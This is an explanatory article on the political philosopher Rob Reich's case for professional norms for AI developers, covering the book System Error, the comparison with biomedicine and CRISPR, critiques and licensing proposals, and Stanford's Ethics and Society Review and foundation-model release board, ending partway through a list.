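# Rob Reich on AI ethics and professional norms for AI developers

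## Rob Reich, Stanford HAI and the argument of "System Error" (2018 to 2021)

Rob Reich is a political philosopher at Stanford University who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that the people who develop AI belong to an immature profession, without the shared ethical rules that biomedical researchers have built up, and that it needs such rules as well as laws behind them. He came to this view from a wider quarrel with the technology industry, which he and two Stanford colleagues set out in 2021 in the book *System Error: Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot*. (He is not Robert Reich, the US Secretary of Labor under Bill Clinton.)

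Professional norms are rules of conduct that the members of a profession enforce on one another, wherever they work, through reputation, publication and exclusion. A researcher who breaks them may be unable to publish in journals or find colleagues willing to collaborate. Self-regulation is the wider term for any rules that an industry or a profession sets for itself, as opposed to rules that a government sets. Its narrowest form is a single company's code of conduct. Reich and his co-authors want more professional norms but think that companies cannot police themselves. These views are in slight tension but compatible, because professional norms are only one kind of self-regulation.

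### From philanthropy to technology

Reich taught sixth grade in Houston before graduate school, and his early books were about democracy and education. He then began writing about philanthropy. *Just Giving* (2018) asks how large donors, even well-meaning ones, fit into a democracy. That year he told Nonprofit Quarterly's podcast that citizens should scrutinize such power before feeling grateful for it. When the podcast's host asked him in 2021 what donors and technologists had in common, he answered that in both cases a few people make choices that citizens ought to make together.

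By then he directed Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society and was associate director of the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which aims to advance AI research, education, policy and practice for human benefit. Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich*, a profile current in December 2026, lists him as associate director and senior fellow. Stanford Impact Labs' *Rob Reich* lists him as a former associate director, but HAI is the better authority on its own staff.

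*System Error* grew out of a course Reich taught with Mehran Sahami, a computer scientist and former Google engineer who helped invent email spam filtering, and Jeremy Weinstein, a political scientist who had worked in the Obama White House. In the College Board's *Patching the Technology of Democracy*, Weinstein dates their effort to 2016, when they began looking for a way to counter what he calls tech utopianism on campus. Stanford News' *We all have the power to shape the future of technology* (2021) gives the date as 2018, for a class called Computers, Ethics and Public Policy, which became Ethics, Public Policy and Technological Change. The earlier date probably marks the start of planning and the later one the first class. Students had to play the roles of engineer, policymaker and philosopher. About 300 enrolled each year, and the three professors also ran an evening version for working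 technologists.

Computer science was Stanford's most popular major, with nearly a fifth of the students, and its graduates earned more than $125,000 on average. Weinstein told Nonprofit Quarterly that when he asked a class to define the public interest, one student reasoned that members of the public need only look to their own interest, because that was the public interest. About three months before the pandemic, the three decided to write for a wider audience, and HarperCollins published "System Error" on September 7, 2021.

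### How the optimization mindset spreads

*System Error* starts with how engineers learn to think. In an extract published by Time, it argues that computer science courses often define an algorithm's goal as finding the optimal solution to a computational problem, and that some graduates come to approach life the same way. *Can Big Tech Serve Democracy?*, a review essay by Farrell and Weyl (2021), describes the method step by step. The engineer picks a quantity to maximize or minimize and turns it into an objective function, which ranks the possible solutions from best to worst. The engineer then works out which resources are available and which limits are fixed, finds the best solution within them, and keeps revising the estimates as data come in. The method is useful once someone has picked the right quantity, but it doesn't help them pick it.

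An early example in *System Error* is Soylent, a powdered meal replacement that the engineer Rob Rhinehart began living on in 2013. Rhinehart listed more than thirty nutrients that the body needs, ordered them online and blended them, because he thought shopping, cooking and cleaning up wasted time and money. Soylent provides nutrients cheaply and quickly, but it doesn't serve the other reasons people eat, such as pleasure, company and keeping up a culture. *System Error* concedes in its first chapter, part of which is available on Perlego, that nobody has to buy Soylent, but it worries about the same way of thinking in products that people cannot avoid.

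Engineers usually optimize a stand-in for what people value. Nobody can compute human flourishing, so a company picks something it can count, and in time that measure becomes the goal. *System Error* calls this a "bad proxy". Sahami's example for the College Board is YouTube, which optimizes the time people spend watching because more watching means more advertising. He thinks most parents would say their children already watch far too much. A company can also achieve the goal it chose and do damage elsewhere, which *System Error* calls a "success disaster". Factory farms cut the time it takes to raise a chicken from 55 days to 35, but harmed the climate and public health.

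Venture capitalists then help spread the result. They buy stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will become enormous, so they want growth first. In The Browser's *System Error*, an interview with all three authors, Weinstein says that products therefore reach everyone before anybody understands their consequences. Farrell and Weyl highlight the book's account of Objectives and Key Results, a management method from Intel that aligned engineering with profit by tying work to measurable targets. Once a company dominates, users find it hard to leave. In *Facebook isn’t the only problem*, an opinion piece for CNN, Reich, Sahami and Weinstein observe that few people want to rebuild their network of Facebook friends on another site.

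*System Error* describes a race between disruption and democracy. In the talk on which the Computer History Museum's *Rebooting Big Tech* (2021) is based, Weinstein traced this race back 150 years, to the telegraph and the telephone. In his account, private firms innovate, and one comes to dominate, partly because infrastructure is expensive to build. It then uses its position to influence politics. Government eventually regulates, but the rules stay the same while the technology changes, until there is a new chance to revise them. Weinstein says the federal government chose to lag in the latest round. He says politicians in the 1990s set out to make a "regulatory oasis" for the internet, and that the government has since let its own technical expertise decline and relied on experts supplied by lobbyists.

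Reich thinks the worst effect of the optimization mindset is that it breeds contempt for democracy. He once attended a private dinner in Silicon Valley where founders, investors and researchers discussed creating a new state to speed up science. When he asked whether it would be a democracy, he was told that democracy is too slow and that a "beneficent technocrat" should be in charge. In the Stanford HAI interview *Rebooting the System* (2021), he responds that democratic institutions were never meant to optimize. Optimizing requires an agreed goal, and citizens do not agree on goals. Democracy gives them a fair way to keep settling their disagreements, with an equal voice for each. Most of the argument of *System Error* depends on this claim, because otherwise a wiser engineer with a better metric could solve the problem. If Reich is right, no metric that a company picks by itself will be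 enough, however well-meaning the company is.

### Facebook's growth metric

The book's clearest example is Facebook. Its stated mission was to bring the world closer together, but closeness is hard to measure, so the company pursued growth in users instead. In a 2016 internal memo, Facebook vice president Andrew Bosworth defended this choice, writing that the company believed in connecting people so deeply that anything that connected more of them more often was "de facto good". By Farrell and Weyl's account, he extended this reasoning to questionable privacy practices and to occasional deaths from bullying and from terrorist attacks organized on the platform.

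The quantity to maximize was user growth, and the value behind it was human connection. Written as an objective function, Bosworth's rule gives growth a positive weight and everything else a weight of zero, so a loss of privacy or a rise in hate speech and misinformation could not count against a change that brought in more users.

The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others. By September 2021 the Wall Street Journal had reported from internal documents that Facebook knew its products did harm, such as to Instagram users' self-esteem, and often made little effort to fix it. The authors discussed those reports in NPR's *New Book Answers The Questions* (2021). The link to political division is less settled. Farrell and Weyl mention research suggesting that algorithms built to hold attention drew many users toward radicalizing material, and other work suggesting that social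 media just made it easier for angry people to find falsehoods they already wanted.

*System Error* argues that elected legislators should set the terms for weighing free expression against dignity, with outside researchers able to see the data and auditors able to check which content the algorithms amplify. It holds that the decision should not have been left to Mark Zuckerberg, whom Reich calls the "unelected governor" of the speech of more than 3 billion people, or to a better-behaved chief executive in his place. Weinstein says that weighing these values takes no engineering knowledge, so everyone has a part in it.

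*System Error* argues that letting users leave if they object is not enough. Sahami compares the problem to road safety. About a million people worldwide die on the roads each year, and nobody responds by telling people to stop driving. Drivers still make their own choices, but within a system of lanes, stop signs and traffic lights that no driver could have set up alone.

### Remedies, and the case against leaving it to companies

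Weinstein wants technologists to develop a professional ethic of responsibility like the one medicine built up over generations. Reich says a single compulsory ethics class would not achieve this and that universities must teach ethics throughout the curriculum. Sahami describes Embedded EthiCS, a joint project with Harvard, MIT and others that brings ethical dilemmas into technical teaching. Weinstein argues that law alone is not enough because government often cannot see a technology coming until it has arrived, whereas the people building it can, and their sense of duty can guide them before any law exists.

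Reich, Sahami and Weinstein want companies to raise ethical questions while a product is still in development, and Sahami wants a firm to scrap a technology if its prototypes reveal problems that nobody can fix. Amazon did roughly that. *System Error*, a short summary of the book, describes how the company tried in 2014 to automate the screening of résumés. Its engineers trained a system on past applications to predict whom to hire, but the system marked down résumés that included the term "women". The engineers could not remove all the bias, and Amazon dropped the project. The case is mixed evidence for the book's argument because Amazon's own checks worked, while Sahami worries about the systems that nobody checked.

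Reich considers it a mistake to appoint a chief ethics officer, since everyone else can then treat ethics as somebody else's job. He wants the pressure on management to come largely from employees, whom technology companies compete hard to hire. Employee pressure is the weakest of his remedies, and Reich himself supplied some of the evidence against it. He told NPR that Facebook had hired capable people to deal with its harms and that they had very little power there. *After the Disruption*, Rose's (2021) Wall Street Journal review, also mentions researchers at Facebook who tried in vain to make the news feed less toxic.

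The longest list of recommendations in "System Error" is for government. The book calls for a federal privacy law that would make companies explain in plain language what data they collect and ask for consent. It also calls for common technical standards, so that people can take their data and social connections to a rival network, and independent audits of algorithms that make high-stakes decisions. Reich adds antitrust action and tax incentives that favor keeping workers over replacing them with machines. Sahami does not go as far as calling for Facebook to be broken up. He argues that smaller firms would handle misinformation worse, and he expects closer scrutiny to change the company's behavior, as an antitrust suit once changed Microsoft's. To support these measures, "System Error" recommends that lawmakers again have their own technical advisers.

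Reich and his co-authors call self-regulation "a dead end" in the CNN piece, which they wrote just after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told Congress that the company had ignored or buried its own research on harm. They expect profit to win when it conflicts with safety. Sahami thinks people in the industry are by and large good, but that a society should not have to count on it. Their argument is about firms, so it leaves room for rules that engineers enforce on one another across firms. A profession can punish conduct that an employer rewards, though it may not do so.

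### Reviews

Publishers Weekly found the suggestions in *System Error* evenhanded and nuanced, and Kirkus Reviews called the book illuminating.

The sharpest attack on *System Error* was *Reboot Required*, a review in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. It discussed the book's example of DoNotPay, an app by the Stanford graduate Joshua Browder that helps people contest parking tickets. *System Error* treats the app as a warning because tickets keep fire hydrants and disabled spaces clear and pay for city services, while Browder's private view that they are a tax on the vulnerable now spreads from city to city. The reviewer objected that the app gives citizens power against an opaque bureaucracy. The reviewer has the stronger argument on this example, since the law already lets drivers appeal and Browder only made appealing easier.

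The same reviewer asked why regulators should be immune to mindless optimization, and gave the example of a California assemblywoman who pushed to reclassify gig drivers despite protests from drivers. Reich's text supports a decent reply, since he claims only that citizens can contest and replace what officials do, not that officials are wiser than engineers. California's voters later exempted app-based drivers through a ballot measure, but only after the companies had paid for a very expensive campaign, which falls well short of the fair refereeing he has in mind.

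The reviewer also objects to the authors' proposals on speech, quoting their call for anti-trolling laws to protect journalists and limits on the spread of posts that fail a fact-check. In the United States, the reviewer argues, the government may not police free expression outside strict bounds. In their CNN piece, the authors ask for much less: access for independent researchers, audits, and outside checks on whether platforms follow their own published policies. The objection doesn't apply to these measures, because none of them has officials deciding what people may say, but it stands for the anti-trolling laws, which might. Kirkus Reviews notes that the authors themselves report that actual hate speech online is surprisingly rare, which does not help their case.

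Reviewers of several persuasions complained that the book is better at diagnosing problems than at prescribing solutions. Swisher (2021), reviewing it for the New York Times in *What went wrong with Big Tech*, called it a noble effort but a "laundry list", with one short chapter on solutions. Rose found most of the fixes too high-minded and general to inspire confidence, but credited the book with spelling out what needs fixing. In the interview with The Browser, Reich answered that he and his coauthors never meant to write a policy blueprint and wanted to change how people talk about the trade-offs.

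That is a fair answer to Swisher but a weaker one to Farrell and Weyl, who admire the diagnosis and call the reforms thoughtful, but ask how anyone would get them enacted. "System Error" opens with the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and then relies on the same broken politics for the repair. Farrell and Weyl point instead to Taiwan, where the political fight came before the technology policy. Student protesters occupied the legislature for 24 days in 2014 and forced the government to back down over a trade deal. Audrey Tang, a programmer who had helped them, later became digital minister and set up online policymaking platforms that nearly half the population has joined. The closest thing to a reply is Weinstein's advice to start where agreement is already in reach, with data privacy, high-stakes algorithms and the effects of AI on workers, and to let success there rebuild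 some trust in government. He expects the whole repair to take generations.

The complaint about thin remedies also applies to the profession. "System Error" notes that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics for software engineers, but that breaking it carries no real penalty except, presumably, expulsion. In interviews, Reich and his co-authors ask for an ethic like medicine's without saying who would write its rules or what would happen to an engineer who broke them.

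## The case for norms like those of biomedicine (2022)

Over the following year Reich began to say what a professional ethic for AI should contain and which profession it should copy. He gave the fullest version in a June 2022 interview with Stanford HAI, where he compared AI science to a "late-stage teenager", newly aware of its powers and short of the judgment to restrain them. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

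1. AI is a young field that became powerful quickly. Computer science dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and people with degrees in it gained social power only in the 2000s.
2. Older fields restrain their members. Hospitals have ethics committees. Biomedical researchers need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that examines a study on human subjects before it starts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve drug trials.
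3. Hardly anything similar restrains AI researchers. They can train a model as they please, put it to use and share it with people who may misuse it, and bad work costs them nothing professionally.
4. Lawmakers are too far behind the technology to fill the gap alone.
5. So AI researchers need norms of their own, and they should write them before a scandal forces them to.

Reich's argument depends mainly on the claim that AI scientists face no professional consequences for bad work. To support it, he asks audiences whether they can name an AI scientist who was cast out of the field over a model, and in his experience almost nobody can. He imagines a researcher who builds a model to predict from people's faces whether they will commit a crime. Reich considers such work equivalent to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and he suspects it would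 not harm the researcher's career. The audiences' failure to name anyone is weak evidence, since people may not know of the cases that exist, but Reich was still asking the question in 2025 and still had no answer.

Slides from a May 2022 talk, *Silicon vs Carbon* (Reich, 2022), show why he looks to the profession rather than to individual conscience. He distinguishes personal ethics (a person's moral compass), political ethics (laws and policy) and professional ethics (the standards that go with a role). He considers personal ethics important but not especially interesting, because there is no good argument for lying or stealing, and a society has to plan for people who lie and steal anyway. The slides also list an oath, licenses and an academic discipline of bioethics among the safeguards of biomedicine. For computer science, they list only the code of the Association for Computing Machinery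 (ACM).

### What the norms would require

Reich starts from the doctor's promise to do no harm. For AI, he told Stanford HAI, that could mean developers work out how a model might hurt marginalized groups before they release it. They could also agree to get people's consent before scraping their personal data from the open internet, and to limit the use of face recognition in public places by anyone. He would also require "algorithmic impact statements", modeled on the environmental surveys that builders must complete before a large project. A developer would have to show that the risk of bias was minimal before putting a model to use. Model cards, which describe how a model performs, and data sheets, which describe the data behind it, could help with this.

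He had already worked out some of these ideas for biometric technologies, such as face and voice recognition. In January 2022 he and Michele Elam, a Stanford English professor and fellow associate director of HAI, answered a White House request for information on biometrics. *Stanford HAI Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (Elam and Reich, 2022) proposed six principles. Biometric systems should support democratic values, civil liberties and human rights. They should be fair and not discriminate. They should be transparent and explainable, with due process for the people they affect. Civil society organizations should have a say in how governments and companies use them, designers should build in ways to hold the systems accountable, and schools and agencies should teach citizens about AI.

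Much of this is law rather than professional ethics. Elam and Reich suggest that government should update civil rights and antitrust rules, give auditors access to data and source code, and make companies explain automated decisions. The impact statements discussed in the June interview also resemble a legal duty more than a professional norm.

In one passage of the white paper, Elam and Reich give a reason for wanting norms even where good laws exist. They want developers to answer to democratic principles, not only to whatever policy a democratic government has adopted, because some democracies are illiberal or in decline. A developer who merely obeyed the law could build a mass surveillance system for such a government with a clear conscience. Elam and Reich admit that building institutions around principles is far harder than asking for compliance.

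### Company codes, shared norms and law

Reich ranks a company's own code lowest because it doesn't change bad practice at other companies, so society gains little from what he calls the "gold star" on one firm. If a company refuses to sell face recognition to the police, for example, the police can buy it from a competitor, and the public is no safer. He thinks a code starts to matter when it spreads to the whole industry or profession. He may underrate company codes in markets with very few suppliers, where one refusal removes a large part of the supply.

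Reich ranks norms across the profession higher because they still apply when researchers change jobs. He wants the most prominent AI scientists to speak up for them first. In the June interview he also asks for outside regulation, and he does not rank norms above law. He wants auditing agencies with skilled staff, watchdogs such as the Algorithmic Justice League, and existing bodies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which he thinks should be looking at AI hiring tools. He emphasizes norms mainly because researchers can adopt them before lawmakers catch up. He cites a proposed board on the release of large general-purpose models and a Stanford ethics review of grant proposals as early signs of such norms.

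He had sounded less supportive of legal regulation that spring. According to The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’*, he told a Stanford conference that government regulation was premature, because nobody had done the ethical thinking needed to decide on the rules, and that developers must meanwhile learn to police themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the federal audits he had proposed in January. The most likely explanation is that the conference was about foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. These were new, whereas face recognition already had a record of harm that regulators could act on.

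In a November 2022 Guardian op-ed, Reich, Sahami and Weinstein asked the companies behind programs that can write students' essays to do more against misuse. Tech & Learning's *Free AI Writing Tools Can Write Essays in Minutes* reports two of their suggestions. Companies could put all the text that their commercial models generate into an independent repository, so that teachers could check papers against it. They could also set age limits and verify users' ages. Reich again gave timing as the reason, saying that AI had advanced too fast for regulation to keep pace.

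The November call matches the June interview on timing but not on who should act. A year earlier the same three authors had called self-regulation a dead end, and in June Reich had said that corporate standards don't amount to much, but now they were asking companies to restrain themselves. The repository only makes sense as a shared norm, because a student could evade it by using a writing tool from a company that stayed out, and only a professional penalty or a law could bring that company in. The proposal fits Reich's view as a stopgap, but by his own reasoning it would fail as a lasting arrangement.

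### What scientists agreed about CRISPR

Reich's main example of professional norms comes from CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at chosen points. In the June interview he said that Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, woke from a nightmare and asked herself what would happen if Hitler had the tool. She helped bring biomedical researchers together, and they adopted a moratorium on germline editing (changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos). When a researcher later edited human embryos, Reich said, other scientists ostracized him, every professional meeting disinvited him, no journal would publish him, and China eventually imprisoned him. In The Bulwark's account of the spring talk, the rule was "no experimentation on human embryos", and journals and scientific bodies had promised to shut out anyone who broke it.

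Reich (2025) retold the story with two changes in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about government AI safety institutes. In this version, the scientists called for a "voluntary ban", and the Chinese government imprisoned the researcher "for separate reasons".

The scientists agreed to something narrower than any of these versions. Doudna and others met in Napa, California, on January 24, 2015, and less than two months later a group of 18 published recommendations. In *A Prudent Path Forward*, Baltimore, Berg, Botchan and colleagues (2015) wanted to "strongly discourage" any clinical use of germline editing while scientists and governments discussed what it would mean. They also encouraged laboratory research on how well CRISPR works.

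That December the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit in Washington. In *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the organizing committee called clinical germline editing "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that a given use was appropriate. The committee also wanted research on embryos to go ahead, provided nobody used the edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

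The committee deliberately avoided the word that Reich used in 2022. Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* reports that its chair, the biologist David Baltimore, said it had declined to use either "ban" or "moratorium". Asked about Chinese scientists who had edited non-viable human embryos in 2015, he said their work conformed to the statement, so the summit did not agree to a rule against all embryo experiments.

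In 2015, the International Society for Stem Cell Research went further and called for a moratorium on clinical germline editing, according to a table in *Moral reasons to edit the human genome*. *Trust in Science* describes the Napa group's article and a similar one in *Nature* as calls for a voluntary ban on clinical use. Reich's 2025 wording is therefore fair if the ban is taken to cover patients and pregnancies but not laboratory research.

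Neither the Napa article nor the summit statement contains a penalty. The editor of Nature told the summit that his group had rejected papers on germline editing, but he said the reasons were technical faults and breaches of local regulations.

The norm also loosened over time. In 2018 the committee of the second summit still thought the risks too great but said it was time to define a path toward clinical trials (quoted in Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). In 2019 a group that included Eric Lander, a member of the 2015 committee, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, which suggests that the field had not already adopted one.

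### The case of He Jiankui

On November 25, 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos that his team had edited. Their father carried HIV, and the team had targeted CCR5, a gene that allows the virus to enter cells.

*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* supports Reich's account of the condemnation, reporting that more than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars signed a statement denouncing the experiment a day after the announcement. HIV specialists objected that doctors already had ways to prevent infection from father to child. But not every meeting excluded He Jiankui. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* describes how he presented the work within days, in a hastily convened session at the second summit, in Hong Kong.

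On December 30, 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice. It also convicted two other defendants, and none of the three had a license to practice as a doctor. Zou and colleagues identify the provision as Article 336 of China's criminal law, which prohibits unlicensed medical activity. Reich is therefore half right that He was imprisoned for "separate reasons." The court punished unlicensed practice rather than a breach of scientific norms, but that practice was the gene-editing experiment itself.

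The norms made the condemnation fast and nearly unanimous and left no doubt that the experiment was unacceptable, but they did not prevent it. Ethics review did not prevent it either. Zou and colleagues report that the institutional ethics committee did not follow the regulations, which is a problem for proposals to copy IRBs in AI. Norms also depend on colleagues speaking up in time, and it is uncertain how many could have done so. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* notes that the support He Jiankui may have had from scientists in contact with him remains unclear.

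Law backed CRISPR researchers' norms from the start, as well as supplying the punishment. Baltimore and colleagues noted in 2015 that countries with advanced bioscience already banned or tightly regulated human germline editing. In the United States, such an experiment would have needed the FDA's permission. After the scandal, China amended its civil and criminal codes to prohibit implanting edited embryos. The CRISPR example therefore provides little evidence of how well norms would work in AI, where much less law backed them in 2022.

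### How far AI resembles medicine

Three years before Reich's interview, Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, questioned the comparison with medicine in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI by then, many of them closely resembling those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt expected principles to achieve less in AI than they had in medicine. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a legal and professional duty, while a company's developers owe their main duty to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, tested methods for turning principles into daily practice, and boards and courts that can end a doctor's career. AI has no equivalent, and because large teams build AI systems, it is hard to trace a harm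 to one person's decision.

The hardest of these points for Reich to answer is that AI developers have no patients. He can reply that he mostly compares AI with biomedical research, and that a biologist at a laboratory bench has no patients either. He can add that private companies also develop many new therapies. Mittelstadt anticipated this reply and answered that strict regulation keeps those companies from sacrificing patients to profit. If Mittelstadt is right, law is responsible for much of what Reich credits to professional culture. Drug approval is a legal requirement, and in the United States IRB review is mostly a legal requirement too.

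Medicine's long history matters less than it seems to, because its modern rules on human experiments followed atrocities. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, but the Nuremberg Code came a century later, in response to Nazi experiments. The US National Research Act of 1974 responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Reich mentions the same scandals and hopes that the AI field can act without one. The record offers little support for that hope, though the Napa group published its advice more than three years before the first gene-edited babies were born.

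COMPAS, an example in Elam and Reich's own white paper, shows how hard it is to put a principle into practice. The program estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, and its developers called that fair. But among people who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as riskier than white ones. Elam and Reich accept that a designer will struggle to satisfy different conceptions of fairness at once. Developers who follow a norm of checking for unfairness before release would still have to decide which kind to check for.

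Mittelstadt also collected evidence on whether codes change behavior. One study found that the ACM's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior. Codes did have an effect where organizations built them into their culture and enforced them. These findings count against relying on published principles alone, but they fit Reich's view quite well, since he wants people who break norms to face consequences.

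Reich concedes some of the differences. He told Stanford HAI that he doesn't believe medicine's norms can be exported to AI "wholesale", and that they are only a starting point. That is sensible, but it weakens his argument, because the more AI differs from medicine, the less medicine's success shows that the same approach would work in AI.

### Compulsory licenses

Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as face recognition for the police. In 2025 Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, turned this idea into a full proposal in the Washington University Law Review. Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a license, which would require training and proof of competence. A federal board would decide who counts as an AI engineer and work with professional associations to set detailed technical and ethical standards.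 Disciplinary tribunals could suspend or revoke a license, and people harmed by careless work could sue for malpractice.

Sharma draws on structural engineering to address the problem of large teams. After walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981 and killed 114 people, the engineers' professional society held the engineer whose seal was on the design responsible for all of it. An AI profession could likewise hold whoever gives a product final approval responsible for everything from its data to its testing. A license would also protect engineers from their employers. If the profession prohibited the open release of very capable models, for example, Meta could not order its staff to release one.

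The usual objection is that licensed professions protect themselves. Nearly a third of American workers need a license, and the rules can be absurd. On average, cosmetologists must train for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. Sharma replies that half the board's members could come from outside the profession, and that the Federal Trade Commission could bring antitrust cases against abuses. These safeguards need government money and attention, and Sharma reports that state medical boards are short of funds and staff.

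Reich relies on damage to developers' reputations to punish misconduct, whereas licensing would add a legal penalty. The case of He Jiankui supports licensing, since the court convicted him of practicing medicine without a license. But Sharma would exempt academic research and open-source work, arguing that they don't produce systems for public consumption. A researcher who trained the crime-predicting face model that Reich discusses in a university laboratory and posted it online would therefore not need a license. If no other law applied, only the researcher's colleagues could impose a penalty.

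## Three attempts to put norms into practice: grant review, a release board and a public censure

When Reich gave his June 2022 interview, some of his Stanford colleagues were already running one of the arrangements he had in mind. Their Ethics and Society Review (ESR) requires researchers to explain what a project could do to society before they receive a grant. In May, Reich had co-written a plan for a board to advise on who gets access to large AI models, and later in June he helped organize a public condemnation of one developer. A profession without licenses can withhold little from its members besides money, access and reputation, so these attempts are a fair test of how much norms can achieve on their own.

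### Holding back grant money

The ESR grew out of a failed grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, wrote in an email about it that IRBs look for risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, recalls in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that she had put into words an uncertainty he had often faced in his career. Under US rules, IRBs should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and many IRBs decline to review AI projects that don't directly involve human subjects. In 2020 Bernstein and Satz set up the ESR with Margaret Levi, a political scientist, and David Magnus, a bioethicist.

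*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the grant review works. Applicants to Stanford HAI attach a statement, usually about a page long, describing their project's risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then name a principle that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design follows it. The founders added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to the review panel. At least two professors read each of these, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. Applicants receive the comments but not the rating. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects, clears some proposals and asks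 the other applicants for a reply. HAI releases no money until the process is over.

One team from medicine and electrical engineering wanted to build a noninvasive sensor to detect stress at work. The team recognized that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use it to watch people, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team proposed ways to protect the data but did not say what should happen once a company sold the technology. The panel eventually accepted the researchers' promise to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. That promise may influence other engineers, but it does not stop an employer from buying a sensor without those features.

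In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. The panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, or 39 percent of the total, and eventually supported every one. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. That count is the best evidence that the review adds something, because it doesn't depend on researchers' self-reports.

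The better-known results come from a survey of the seed-grant researchers. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues reported in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), the version of the study in the journal PNAS, that all who answered were willing to go through the ESR again, and 58 percent felt it had influenced their project's design. So few answered that the second figure is very rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because 37 percent of the researchers whose proposals the panel had cleared at once said they would do it again only if they had to.

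The survey has other limits, most of which Bernstein and colleagues point out. They had not measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, a third of the projects did not respond, and a few researchers had applied to the program because it included an ethics review. In follow-up interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a concrete change they had made. One of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. A survey like this could not show that the ESR prevented any harm, since the harms would fall on other people, possibly years later.

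The interviews suggest why the process has some effect. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology because it did not want to look foolish in front of the panel. Reich wants to use reputation to punish misconduct after the fact, but here concern for reputation influenced the team before the research began, when the design was still easy to change.

The panel has less power than an IRB. HAI makes the final decision on every grant, and its leadership settles any disagreement between the panel and a team. The Ethics and Society Review's instructions to applicants describe its role as "a coach, not a reviewer". The panel supported every proposal in its first year. That may reflect good coaching, though the stress sensor case suggests the panel was sometimes too easy to satisfy.

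The ESR has lasted, and by November 2024 it had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to a letter its leaders sent to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common risk was bias, found in 80 percent of HAI projects, followed by deliberate misuse, in 61 percent. One team was building a program to predict which new chemicals are toxic and realized that someone could use it to find poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR, which began work on its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Reich hopes a profession will develop rules in roughly this way, with colleagues filling the gaps that hard cases reveal.

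Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due that August, still requires a one-page ESR statement from every applicant. It offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

The ESR's main weakness is that it covers only people seeking money from a program that has adopted it, which leaves out company developers and professors with other funding. In 2023 The Stanford Daily reported that the ESR's staff had begun to extend it beyond HAI to other areas of engineering and technology. The 2024 letter asked the National Science Foundation to have applicants discuss possible harms as well as benefits, which would affect far more researchers than any one university can. For companies, Bernstein and colleagues suggest tying a review to something else that teams compete for, such as permission to hire, but a company would have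 to impose this on itself.

### A board for access to foundation models

In 2022, developers had very different policies on sharing their models. Meta and the volunteer group EleutherAI favored broadly open release. OpenAI let the public send queries to its models but kept the models on its own computers, and Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release*, published that May, the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, the doctoral student Rishi Bommasani, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and Reich objected to each developer setting its policy alone. They argued that a single careless release of a powerful model could harm everyone, and that developers would waste effort if each had to discover the same dangers separately.

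They broke the decision into four questions. The first is what to release. A developer can run tests on a researcher's behalf, let the researcher query the model, or hand over its weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. It can also share the means of building a similar model, such as code, training data or computing time. The second question is whom to release it to, and the choices range from trusted colleagues to approved applicants to the general public. The third is when, and they recommend widening access in stages, each depending on safety tests and enough time for analysis. The fourth is how. They want developers to maintain a release like software, give users a way to report faults, and be obliged to tell them about changes.

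A review board would help developers answer these questions case by case. Suppose a computer scientist at a small university wants to find out whether a language model repeats people's phone numbers and home addresses from its training data. Her proposal would go through five steps:

1. The developer posts a call for proposals, which names the model on offer and the research the developer thinks most urgent. In this case privacy is on the list.
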